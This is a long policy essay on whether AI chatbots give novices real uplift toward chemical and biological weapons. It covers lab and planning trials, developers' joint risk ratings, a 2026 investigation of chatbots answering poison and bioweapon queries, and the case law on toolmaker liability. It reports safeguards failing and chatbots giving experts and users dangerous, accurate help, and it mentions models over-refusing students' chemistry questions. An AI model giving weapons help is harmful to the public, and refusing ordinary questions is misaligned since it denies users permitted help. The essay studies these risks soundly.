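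*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who tested public chatbots and got strikingly detailed suggestions about acquiring, assembling and deploying pathogens. Because experts know what to ask for and can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, such a test is a reasonable check on a model's safeguards but a poor guide to what a novice would get from the same chatbot.

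When researchers give models to novices, the gains on written work are large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Gupta and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that its 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without. In one task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper in advance, which they think probably narrowed the gap. The British institute got a similar figure. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

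### The laboratory trial in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether gains like these also occur in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block some dangerous requests, were off.

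Participants tried five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

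This result leaves open whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

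Other measurements in the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models finished about six days sooner. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves a little less weight than the main result.

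That is far below the four- or fivefold gains on written work, and some of the trial's details suggest why. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for a task that involved genetic sequences. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

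The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. Its participants also had little practice with chatbots, with only four hours of training. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial excluded the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

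We can only guess how much of this carries over to chemistry. If Danzig is right that chemistry is more like following a recipe, written instructions might help a novice more in chemistry than in biology. Nobody appears to have published a trial that would answer the question. Gupta and colleagues list three earlier studies, including Hong's, in which people did laboratory work with and without a model, and all three are in biology. A chemistry trial could use harmless reactions that require the same skills, much as Hong's tasks stood in for more dangerous work.

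### The planning trial that included chemistry

Gupta and colleagues ran the one large trial with a separate chemistry arm. They recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in the relevant science but had no degree in it. Participants were asked to write plans for an attack. In the chemistry arm, the imaginary attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event. The researchers chose the agent and the target, and the participants planned the rest, from obtaining materials to release.

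The trial split the 137 people in the chemistry arm into three groups:

| Group | First session (six hours) | Second session (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 people | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the model |
| 47 people | Wrote a plan with a search engine | None |
| 45 people | Wrote a plan with the model | None |

Technical experts and specialists in terrorism then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The researchers had decided in advance to count the model's help as material uplift only if at least one score improved by a tenth or more of its full range, and by a statistically significant amount, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

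The results for chemistry did not meet that standard. The model produced no detectable improvement in the science of the chemical plans. Plans revised with the model did improve operationally, for example in their chance of escaping police attention, and this gain came close to the threshold. But the people revising them had four more hours to think, and no group revised a plan without the model, so the study cannot separate the model's effect from that of the extra time.

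The graders also rated the model's teaching, which reached the level of an expert instructor in 69% of the rated cases in the chemistry arm, against 19% in biology. Yet the chemistry plans people wrote with the model were no better technically than the ones people wrote with a search engine. This is the clearest evidence in chemistry that a model can give good answers without providing uplift, and it supports the toolmaker's premise.

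This trial supports the premise less than it may seem to, because the researchers set the threshold for "material" uplift at a tenth of the range, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. In the invented example above, the model doubled the expected deaths by raising the success rate from 1% to 2%, a change far below that threshold. With around 45 people in a group, the trial could hardly have detected such a change anyway. The trial is still decent evidence against the claim that this model gives beginners a large technical gain. The same method did find material uplift for radiological weapons, so it can detect uplift of that size.

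The graders' estimates of success are harder to trust. On average, the technical experts put the model-assisted chemical plans' chances of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties at 11% each. Together, these figures imply that a release is almost certain to harm 100 people. In the historical cases, only 11 of the 214 uses of an agent harmed that many, or about 5%. Part of the gap arises because the imaginary attacker was aiming at a crowd, while many real poisoners were not. But the experts were also guessing about attacks that no one could be allowed to carry out, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

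The researchers excluded complete beginners from the trial, who they thought could not act on the advice, and people with a degree or equivalent experience, who they thought could manage without it. The second exclusion is debatable, because a trained chemist who has never thought about storage, delivery or avoiding the police could still learn a lot. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at Amazon, which used the results in deciding how to release the model, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the trial.

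### What lies behind joint chemical and biological ratings

Developers use evidence of this kind to rate their models, and they choose each model's safeguards based on its rating. In July 2025 OpenAI rated one of its products "High" for biology and chemistry together. It did so as a precaution, treating the model as if it had reached the threshold without firm proof that it had. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, also treat the two fields together. The company's CB-1 threshold concerns giving people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones.

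The evidence behind joint ratings is mostly about biology. OpenAI's description of the path to a weapon, as quoted by Gupta and colleagues, includes a stage called "magnification", which fits growing a pathogen better than making a chemical. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, and gives no chemical reason. OpenAI reportedly lowered that rating in the autumn, but The Decoder doesn't mention any test result that led to the change.

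Anthropic's human trials, as listed by Gupta and colleagues, show the same imbalance. The trial that found a clear gain, in 2025, dealt mainly with biological weapons. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and people with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, but each condition had only eight to ten people. An earlier trial, from 2024, covered several kinds of weapon and found no significant uplift among 30 experts, but it used Claude 3, which is now several generations old.

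Other developers and laboratories test chemistry more lightly as well:

| Who tested | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova 2.0 Lite) | 1,273 multiple-choice questions, a test of long written answers and a test of virology troubleshooting | 408 multiple-choice questions and a set of chemical images |
| Beam's developers | Questions, tests of acting as an agent, refusal tests and a trial with people | Multiple-choice questions and refusal tests |
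| Shanghai AI Lab | Questions about hazardous knowledge and a test of troubleshooting protocols | Questions about hazardous knowledge |

The last row comes from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered 18 models from China, Europe and the United States. The lab could not rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, where a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. It said a firmer claim would require a detailed study of how an attack might happen. A reader who sees only the joint rating could easily mistake this uncertainty for a finding about chemical weapons.

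Developers have sensible reasons to study biological risk more than chemical risk. The worst biological case is far worse than the worst chemical one, so a developer with limited money will study it first. The same refusals and monitoring can also cover both fields. Researchers then reason about chemical risk by analogy. Alampara and colleagues write that the worry about models and biological risk "extends analogously" to chemistry, because in both fields a model might give novices harmful knowledge they couldn't easily find.

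The analogy between biology and chemistry is a reasonable starting point, but the planning trial shows that the two fields can differ widely. The model gave expert-level instruction much more often in chemistry than in biology, and it improved the operational side of chemical plans but not the science. Gupta and colleagues conclude that each field needs its own evaluation. They also cite a review of developers' reports that found none met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A joint rating of "High" may be right about biology even if chemistry has barely been tested. A developer who wants to justify a chemical safeguard, or a government that wants to require one, therefore has good reason to ask for the chemistry results separately.

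### The July 2026 investigation

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 provides evidence from outside the laboratory (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). It found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of these queries were about poisons (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026). The investigation also found similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*).

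The queries don't show how many of the people asking intended to cause harm. Someone who types a question about poison may be a would-be killer, a crime novelist, a worried parent or a student testing the software. The number of queries is therefore a poor substitute for the number of serious attempts in the formula. It could be far too high, since most people who ask will never try anything, or too low, since "hundreds" includes only the queries that came to light.

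The answers are more troubling, because ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes failed to stop it from giving dangerous help. Pearl, quoting the Journal, writes that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate". Employees reportedly said that high school biology students could have followed some of the instructions. Press summaries differ on how often ChatGPT gave such help. CybersecAsia's wording suggests that the hundreds of users generally got workable answers, whereas Pearl and The Decoder attribute accurate or step-by-step help only to some of the exchanges. Pearl mentions no chemists among the reviewers, which is odd if most of the queries were about poisons.

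Accuracy alone doesn't establish uplift either, because a correct answer may also be in a library. The New York Times reported that members of the jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles so that they could jump, then used them in an attack. Pearl notes that a good book on motorcycle riding would probably have helped them too. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create new risks with fast, tailored knowledge or only make existing information easier to find.

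Neither Pearl nor The Decoder describes any poisoning or attack resulting from the exchanges. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police. It says it reports conversations when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm, so by that rule it must have judged that none of these cases posed such a risk. Nobody outside the company could check that judgement. A banned user can also open another account or switch to another model.

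The investigation does not measure how much a chatbot adds, which is the main quantity the toolmaker's premise depends on. It is better evidence about safeguards and about what a developer can learn from monitoring its own service. OpenAI could learn more from the material it already has. Experts have graded ChatGPT's answers for accuracy, and they could grade a search engine's results for the same questions. The difference would be a first estimate of what the chatbot contributed, at least to the information people obtained, and getting it would cost far less than a laboratory trial.

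## When being a general tool excuses the maker

Suppose a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner real help, and he uses it to kill people. The toolmaker's premise is that the developer is still not answerable, because it made a general tool and someone else chose to commit the crime.

"Answerable" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished causing a harm, being legally liable for it, and having a role that carries duties. A lifeguard, for example, has a duty to watch over swimmers even if he did nothing to put them in danger. The premise is most convincing as a claim about blame for the crime, and much less convincing as a claim that developers have no duties at all.

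### The wrongdoer's choice

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by Hart and Tony Honoré, describes a principle that most people apply without thinking. When someone freely and deliberately does harm, we usually trace the harm to that person and look no further back. If a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife, for example, we usually blame the customer and not the shop that sold it. The principle treats adults as responsible for their own acts. It is also practical, because a business that had to answer for every customer's crime could hardly sell anything.

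English law has a version of this principle, with an exception. Oh's prize-winning Oxford student essay, *Should Generative AI Have a Significant Effect on Questions of Liability*, explains that people generally have no duty to prevent the deliberate wrongdoing of others. But someone who negligently creates a source of danger can be liable if a stranger might foreseeably set it off. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended on a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The driver's employer had to pay. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The cinema's owners did not have to pay, largely because they did not know that intruders had already been lighting fires there.

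AI developers can't plead ignorance, as the cinema's owners could. They test their models for help with chemical weapons, and some publish thresholds for it. But they know only that someone may try to use the models this way. A carmaker also knows that some robbers will drive away from banks in its cars, and nobody holds it responsible for the robberies. Foreseeable misuse is therefore not enough to make a maker responsible. In the case of the unattended horses, the danger was also acute, and the driver could easily have prevented the accident.

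The power to prevent harm also matters in moral arguments about technology. In *A Tech Blame Game*, Ware would weigh people's relative power and knowledge, and whether anyone tried to stop the wrong. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies similar reasoning to companies whose civilian AI is likely to end up in armed conflict. It argues that these companies must address the outcomes they can reasonably foresee, and can reduce or even eliminate their moral responsibility by taking three linked, technically feasible actions. On this view, making a general-purpose product doesn't excuse a developer unless it also acts responsibly.

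Oh reaches a similar conclusion about AI, using the example of a criminal who gets a commercial AI system to help him write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Oh argues that the AI company should be liable because it knowingly released a product with safety flaws when it could have limited access or strengthened the safeguards. The criminal's choice would not remove the company's liability, since in English law a stranger's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation only if it was unlikely.

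That last step is less certain for chemical weapons. Ransomware is common, but mass chemical attacks are so rare that a court might well call any particular one unlikely. But the number of possible deaths can make a precaution reasonable even against a remote danger. A court could therefore find that a developer was careless and still decide that the attacker's choice broke the chain of causation.

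Criminal law can also punish people who ignore a known danger, even if they intend no harm. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. A jury convicted her of murder. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had ignored a known design flaw to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. These cases offer limited support for duties on AI developers, because no criminal used the Pinto to cause the fire, and a dog does not choose freely in the way a murderer does.

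### Why harmless uses should matter

Most of a chatbot's users are harmless, but it isn't obvious why this should excuse the company from responsibility for the others. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies* (2024), Grimmelmann and Widder called the argument that a technology's generality excuses its maker "superficially intuitive" but puzzling, and asked why a technology's other uses should override its harmful ones. They identified six factors that explain when the argument is persuasive and used them to analyse generative AI. The abstract doesn't list the factors or give the result of that analysis.

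One plausible reason to excuse the maker of a general tool is that restricting the tool also restricts its harmless users. The computer scientist Ed Felten coined the phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the hope of building a machine that can do everything except bad things. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) extends his point to generative AI, with the design of a dangerous molecule as one example. There is no simple, reliable way to stop a computer from ever doing that without ruining the general abilities that make it useful.

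Felten's point is a good reason not to demand perfection from developers, but it does little to excuse them from taking easy precautions that work some of the time. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* itself accepts that people can constrain generative systems in various ways, and denies only that one method will work everywhere. Being a general tool is a much better excuse for giving help with synthesis, which ordinary chemists need, than for giving help with releasing a poison in a crowd, which almost nobody has a legitimate need for.

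Another possible reason to excuse the maker of a general tool is that it can't foresee how the tool will be used. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a model built for one task knows its final use and often works with the customer, while many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee. The paper connects this to a general reluctance to hold makers liable when their systems have substantial lawful uses. It is clearly right that many uses are hard to foresee, but developers can still foresee particular ones, and the leading developers have already written that their models might help design chemical weapons.

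### Five Supreme Court decisions

American courts have considered the toolmaker's excuse mostly in copyright disputes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because the recorder was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Many owners recorded a programme only to watch it later, which the Court considered lawful. The Court also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale.

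*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited that protection. Grokster and another company gave away file-sharing software that people used overwhelmingly to copy music and films without permission. The software also had lawful uses, but the companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a similar service that had closed after a court order. The justices unanimously ruled that lawful uses don't protect a company that promotes unlawful ones, and sent the case back to the lower courts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2025), a one-page statement of the question in a later case, quotes the test that a business is liable if it "distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". A clear statement or other active steps must show that object. The *Grokster* opinion added that failing to filter out illegal copying would not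 by itself make a company liable if its product also had substantial lawful uses. By this reasoning, an AI company would lose the excuse if it advertised its model's help with nerve agents, but not if it merely had poor safeguards.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, claiming that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct was not aiding and abetting under a federal antiterrorism statute. As Just Security explains, the test requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and a company does not meet it by providing generic services that criminals later misuse.

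*Taamneh* is the closest of these decisions to the subject of chemical weapons, because victims of a chemical attack by a listed foreign terrorist group could sue under the same statute. Their case against a chatbot's developer might be stronger than the one against Twitter. The relatives never showed that the platforms had played any part in the nightclub attack itself, whereas a chatbot that helped plan an attack would be directly connected to it. The Court also accepted that selling sufficiently dangerous goods to a terrorist group could count as aiding a foreseeable attack, but it had no reason to consider whether advice could be dangerous enough.

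Mexico sued seven American gun makers, claiming that they knowingly supplied dealers whose illegal sales armed drug cartels. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that others commit with their guns, but not if the maker knowingly broke a law on gun sales, for instance by aiding a dealer's illegal sale. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such aid. Mexico had not pointed to particular illegal sales that the makers assisted. It also said that some of the guns were designed to appeal to cartels, but the Court observed that they appealed to lawful buyers too.

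The defendant in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), an internet provider with millions of customers, knew much more about individual wrongdoers. A monitoring company sent Cox notices linking its subscribers' connections to more than 160,000 instances of alleged piracy, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox warned customers and suspended some of them, but record companies argued that it should have done more. Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* reports that a jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019 over the copying of more than 10,000 works. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

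The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2026, and no justice dissented. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the company actively encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* quotes the opinion's statement that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient".

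This was a significant change. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard, under which a company could be liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but did not join the majority opinion. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026), sees possible implications for generative AI services. Jeremy Howard compared models with browsers and calculators in 2024. His premise about who is answerable was already a fair reading of this branch of American law, and the ruling has strengthened it.

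Prosecutors have faced a similar requirement to prove purpose. Just Security compares the cases against Backpage, a website that carried prostitution adverts, and FedEx. Backpage's staff rewrote adverts to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and prosecutors won convictions against three more. The government accused FedEx of delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but FedEx had served those pharmacies just as it served everyone else. Prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial.

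Just Security concludes that courts look at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. Detail counted against Backpage because its employees knew what they were editing. A chatbot can also give very detailed help, but it does so automatically for millions of people with ordinary questions, so the detail is weak evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

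### What the decisions leave open

All five decisions are about who pays for another person's wrong. None of them settles whether a legislature may require safety measures from a company that is not to blame. Carmakers have to fit seat belts, although most crashes are some driver's fault. Two of the decisions also depended on statutes that Congress could rewrite. Supporters of duties on developers could even cite *Cox* as a reason to legislate. If courts won't penalise a company for doing too little about misuse it knows of, lawmakers who want it to do more will have to require it by law.

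The five decisions don't cover every kind of lawsuit, and three of them are about copyright, where the loss is money. When people suffer physical injury, the usual claim is negligence, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, not whether it wanted the harm. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main legal basis for claims over the development and release of foundation models (large general-purpose models). In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) consider what testers try to provoke from models, including recipes for an atomic bomb, and argue that AI should not be categorically immune from liability for such output. A developer that would easily win under the *Cox* test could therefore lose a negligence case, although nobody appears to have brought one over a chemical attack.

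A victim who sued for negligence would also have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. This brings uplift back into the argument. If an attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and the model never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked, then among successful attackers who had the model, the share who needed it is:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

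If the model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, as in the earlier invented example, this share is exactly one half. Civil courts normally ask whether something is more likely than not, so the victim would narrowly fail on these figures alone. The figures would be enough only if p₁ were more than twice p₀. Some American courts have used the same arithmetic in cases about exposure to toxic substances. Other evidence could change the result, such as a saved conversation in which the chatbot corrected a mistake that would have ruined the attack.

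A legislature, however, can act without linking a model to particular deaths. In the same example, the model adds 20 expected deaths a decade. Lawmakers could decide that a precaution was worth its cost even though nobody could say which victims would have lived without the model. A safety rule for a developer might therefore be sensible even if the developer never owed damages to any particular victim.

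### Four tools compared

The moral arguments and court cases suggest four questions about a tool and its maker: whether the maker keeps control of the tool after release, whether the maker can see how people use it, whether the tool tailors its answers to the user, and what the maker knows about the specific danger. In the table, "search engine" means one that lists existing pages. A search engine that writes its own summaries belongs partly with the chatbots.

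| Tool | Control after release | Sight of use | Fit of the answer to the user | Knowledge of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The company can remove or demote results, but not the pages themselves | It sees searches and clicks | It selects and ranks what others wrote | General, unless someone reports a page or a search looks alarming |
| Hosted chatbot | The developer can change or withdraw the model and close accounts | It can see conversations, within its privacy commitments | The model writes a new answer and handles follow-up questions | General from testing, and specific when monitoring flags a user |
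| Open-weight model | The developer can't recall copies | It sees nothing on other people's machines | The model writes new answers, perhaps after users have altered it | General from tests before release, and rarely specific |
| Synthesis-planning tool | Full for an online service, almost none for installed copies | An online vendor can see which molecules users enter | The tool proposes a route to the molecule the user names | Every use is chemistry, so a vendor can check requests against control lists |

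An online vendor of planning software can see and control how its product is used, much as a chatbot developer can. It can recognise suspicious requests more easily, because the user has to name a molecule, and it can hardly claim that its tool is general. Yet the specialists who studied AI for the OPCW found that some vendors do little or nothing to check their users. If being a general tool excuses the maker, the makers of specialised chemistry software have less of an excuse than chatbot developers, so it would be strange to impose duties on chatbot developers alone. A government could still start with chatbots because of who uses them, rather than because they are general. Far more people use chatbots, including people with no training who could not operate planning software.

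An open-weight model is the closest match to Sony's video recorder, because the developer's contact with users ends when it publishes the model. The developer has to take any care it owes before release, when it trains and tests the model and decides whether to publish it. It can't have a moral duty to monitor users, because it has no way to do so, but the moral case for careful testing gets stronger.

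The law has treated search engines more leniently than the table might suggest. Oh cites an English ruling that Google was not the publisher of defamatory text in its search results, because it was a mere "facilitator" and did not choose the search terms. A chatbot's user also chooses the words they enter, but Oh treats the chatbot's answer as the company's own product because a chatbot can build on existing material to write something new, whereas a search engine can only find what has already been published.

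In *Cox*, a "tailored" service is one built for infringement, which according to Music Business Worldwide means it has no real commercial use beyond piracy. A chatbot is tailored in a different sense, because it adapts its answers to each user's question, and most of those answers are harmless. Critics are right that chatbots give tailored help and textbooks don't, but this doesn't show that the developer intends anyone to commit a crime.

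Among developers that host their models, those that test and monitor carefully will know more about misuse. If that knowledge makes them more answerable, a company can protect itself by not looking. Criminal law deals with the worst cases through the rule on willful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding the facts much like knowing them. But a company that never set up monitoring may not have deliberately avoided anything. A statutory duty to test handles that case better, because the company can't use ignorance as a defence.

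### Information or a continuing service

Defenders of AI developers can accept everything in the table and still reply that an answer fitted to the user is only information, and that tutors and reference librarians fit answers to people too. This reply has legal weight in the United States, where the First Amendment protects much speech that might help someone do harm. Free Speech Center at MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* argues that the fear of damages leads publishers to suppress lawful speech along with harmful speech, and that AI developers may have even more to fear than newspapers. Unlike an editor, a developer can't read every sentence before it appears. In chemistry, the fear of damages would probably lead developers to build models that refuse ordinary questions from students because a few of them look bad out of context.

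American law does not protect all instructions, however. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. No AI developer would concede anything similar about its chatbot, so the case is far from a precedent against a company that tells its model to refuse.

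Critics reply that a hosted model is a continuing service. A publisher loses control of a textbook once it sells the copy, but a chatbot's developer runs the model again for every question. The developer can therefore screen a request before answering, fix a dangerous answer the next day, and stop serving a user who keeps asking. European law already makes a similar distinction. Network Law Review's *Control = liability* quotes the rule that protects companies that merely transmit other people's information, provided they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents. Cox's network would easily meet these conditions, but a chatbot would not because it writes the contents.

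Spier and Van Loo (2025) partly answer the comparison with newspapers. They argue that economic reasoning no longer justifies broadly shielding online platforms from liability, partly because platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm. Software can screen far more text than any editor could read, but it also makes mistakes, as ChatGPT's answers about poisons in the July 2026 investigation showed. The availability of monitoring therefore supports a duty to make a reasonable effort more than it supports liability for every failure.

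Continuing to provide a service isn't enough to make a company answerable, since Cox kept serving customers it had reason to suspect of piracy, and won. But Cox never produced any of the pirated music. The critics' case requires both that the developer keeps providing the service and that the service itself makes the harmful contribution. This applies to a hosted chatbot, but only weakly to an open-weight model, because someone other than the developer runs it, even though the model still writes the answer.

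Making companies answer for their users also has a drawback, because they then need the power to investigate and police those users and may use it on other behaviour as well. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, calls this the "Reverse Spider-Man Principle" in an essay for Reason: "with great responsibility comes great power". People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers. To find the very few who want to carry out a chemical attack, a developer has to screen everyone's conversations, even if software does the screening and a human sees almost none of them. This is a serious objection to a broad duty to monitor, but it doesn't apply to a duty to test a model before release, when there are no users to watch.

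## How makers of chemicals and other dual-use goods are overseen

Nearly every government in the world requires some firms that make lawful chemical products for farms, hospitals and factories to report what they make and to admit inspectors, partly because someone could turn the same chemicals into weapons. Defenders of AI developers say that special oversight would single them out because governments leave the makers of comparable tools alone. That is true of the makers of browsers and word processors, but not of the chemical industry.

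### What the treaty asks of lawful industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its general purpose criterion depends on what the holder of a chemical intends, which inspectors can't see. The treaty therefore also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what countries must report and which sites inspectors can routinely visit. A chemical's schedule depends on how dangerous it is and how necessary it is to peaceful industry.

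The amounts below come from the treaty's Verification Annex and are yearly totals:

| Group of chemicals | Peaceful use | Site must be declared | Routine inspection possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Above 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for work on protection | At every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
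| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Most organic chemicals on no schedule | Very large-scale industry | Above 200 tonnes (30 tonnes for some groups) | Above 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site that makes 50 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical has to be declared but won't get a routine inspection, while a site that makes the same amount of a Schedule 2 chemical can expect inspectors as well. A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and its government has to approve the places that make them. Oversight under the treaty therefore ranges from no reporting for a small research laboratory to something close to a licence.

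The ban on chemical weapons covers even quantities too small to fall under the reporting rules. A gram of a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone holds it in order to poison people.

The treaty binds states, which must impose its duties on private firms through national law. Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, a legal analysis written for Congress in 2014, quotes the president's message to the Senate, which said that businesses and citizens would be subject to the treaty's obligations and that industry would be subject to "declarations and routine inspection". Each state must also make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law. The American statute exempts peaceful purposes, as the treaty does, and makes it a crime to knowingly "assist or induce, in any way" a violation. That would already cover a developer who deliberately helped a poisoner. A developer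 that tries to stop its model from giving such help, and sometimes fails, doesn't obviously act knowingly.

American senators worried about what international inspectors would do to American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the need to protect industry during inspections drove the compromises that got the implementing law through the Senate. The treaty itself limits routine inspections of Schedule 3 sites to 24 hours unless the host country agrees to more. An AI developer with trade secrets could ask for similar limits, but the chemical precedent gives it little basis for asking to be exempt.

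A chemical company makes the dangerous material itself, whereas an AI developer makes a tool that might help someone who already has the material. Export controls on chemical plant equipment are therefore a closer comparison. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than forty governments, coordinates export controls on chemicals, certain plant equipment, and some related technology and software. Equipment makers may need a licence for a foreign sale even if the customer is honest, but these rules don't require one to design the equipment or sell it at home. The precedent therefore supports checking particular customers better than it supports requiring permission to build.

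### The American programme for securing chemical plants

Treaty inspectors check whether a plant is making weapons, but they aren't responsible for checking whether a thief could break in. From 2007 the United States had a separate security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), run by the Department of Homeland Security and later by its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covered sites that held enough of 300 listed chemicals to be a threat, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*.

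*Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says officials decided which chemical sites were high-risk mainly by the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals there. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7%, were classed as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, computer security and background checks. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could order a site to correct its failings.

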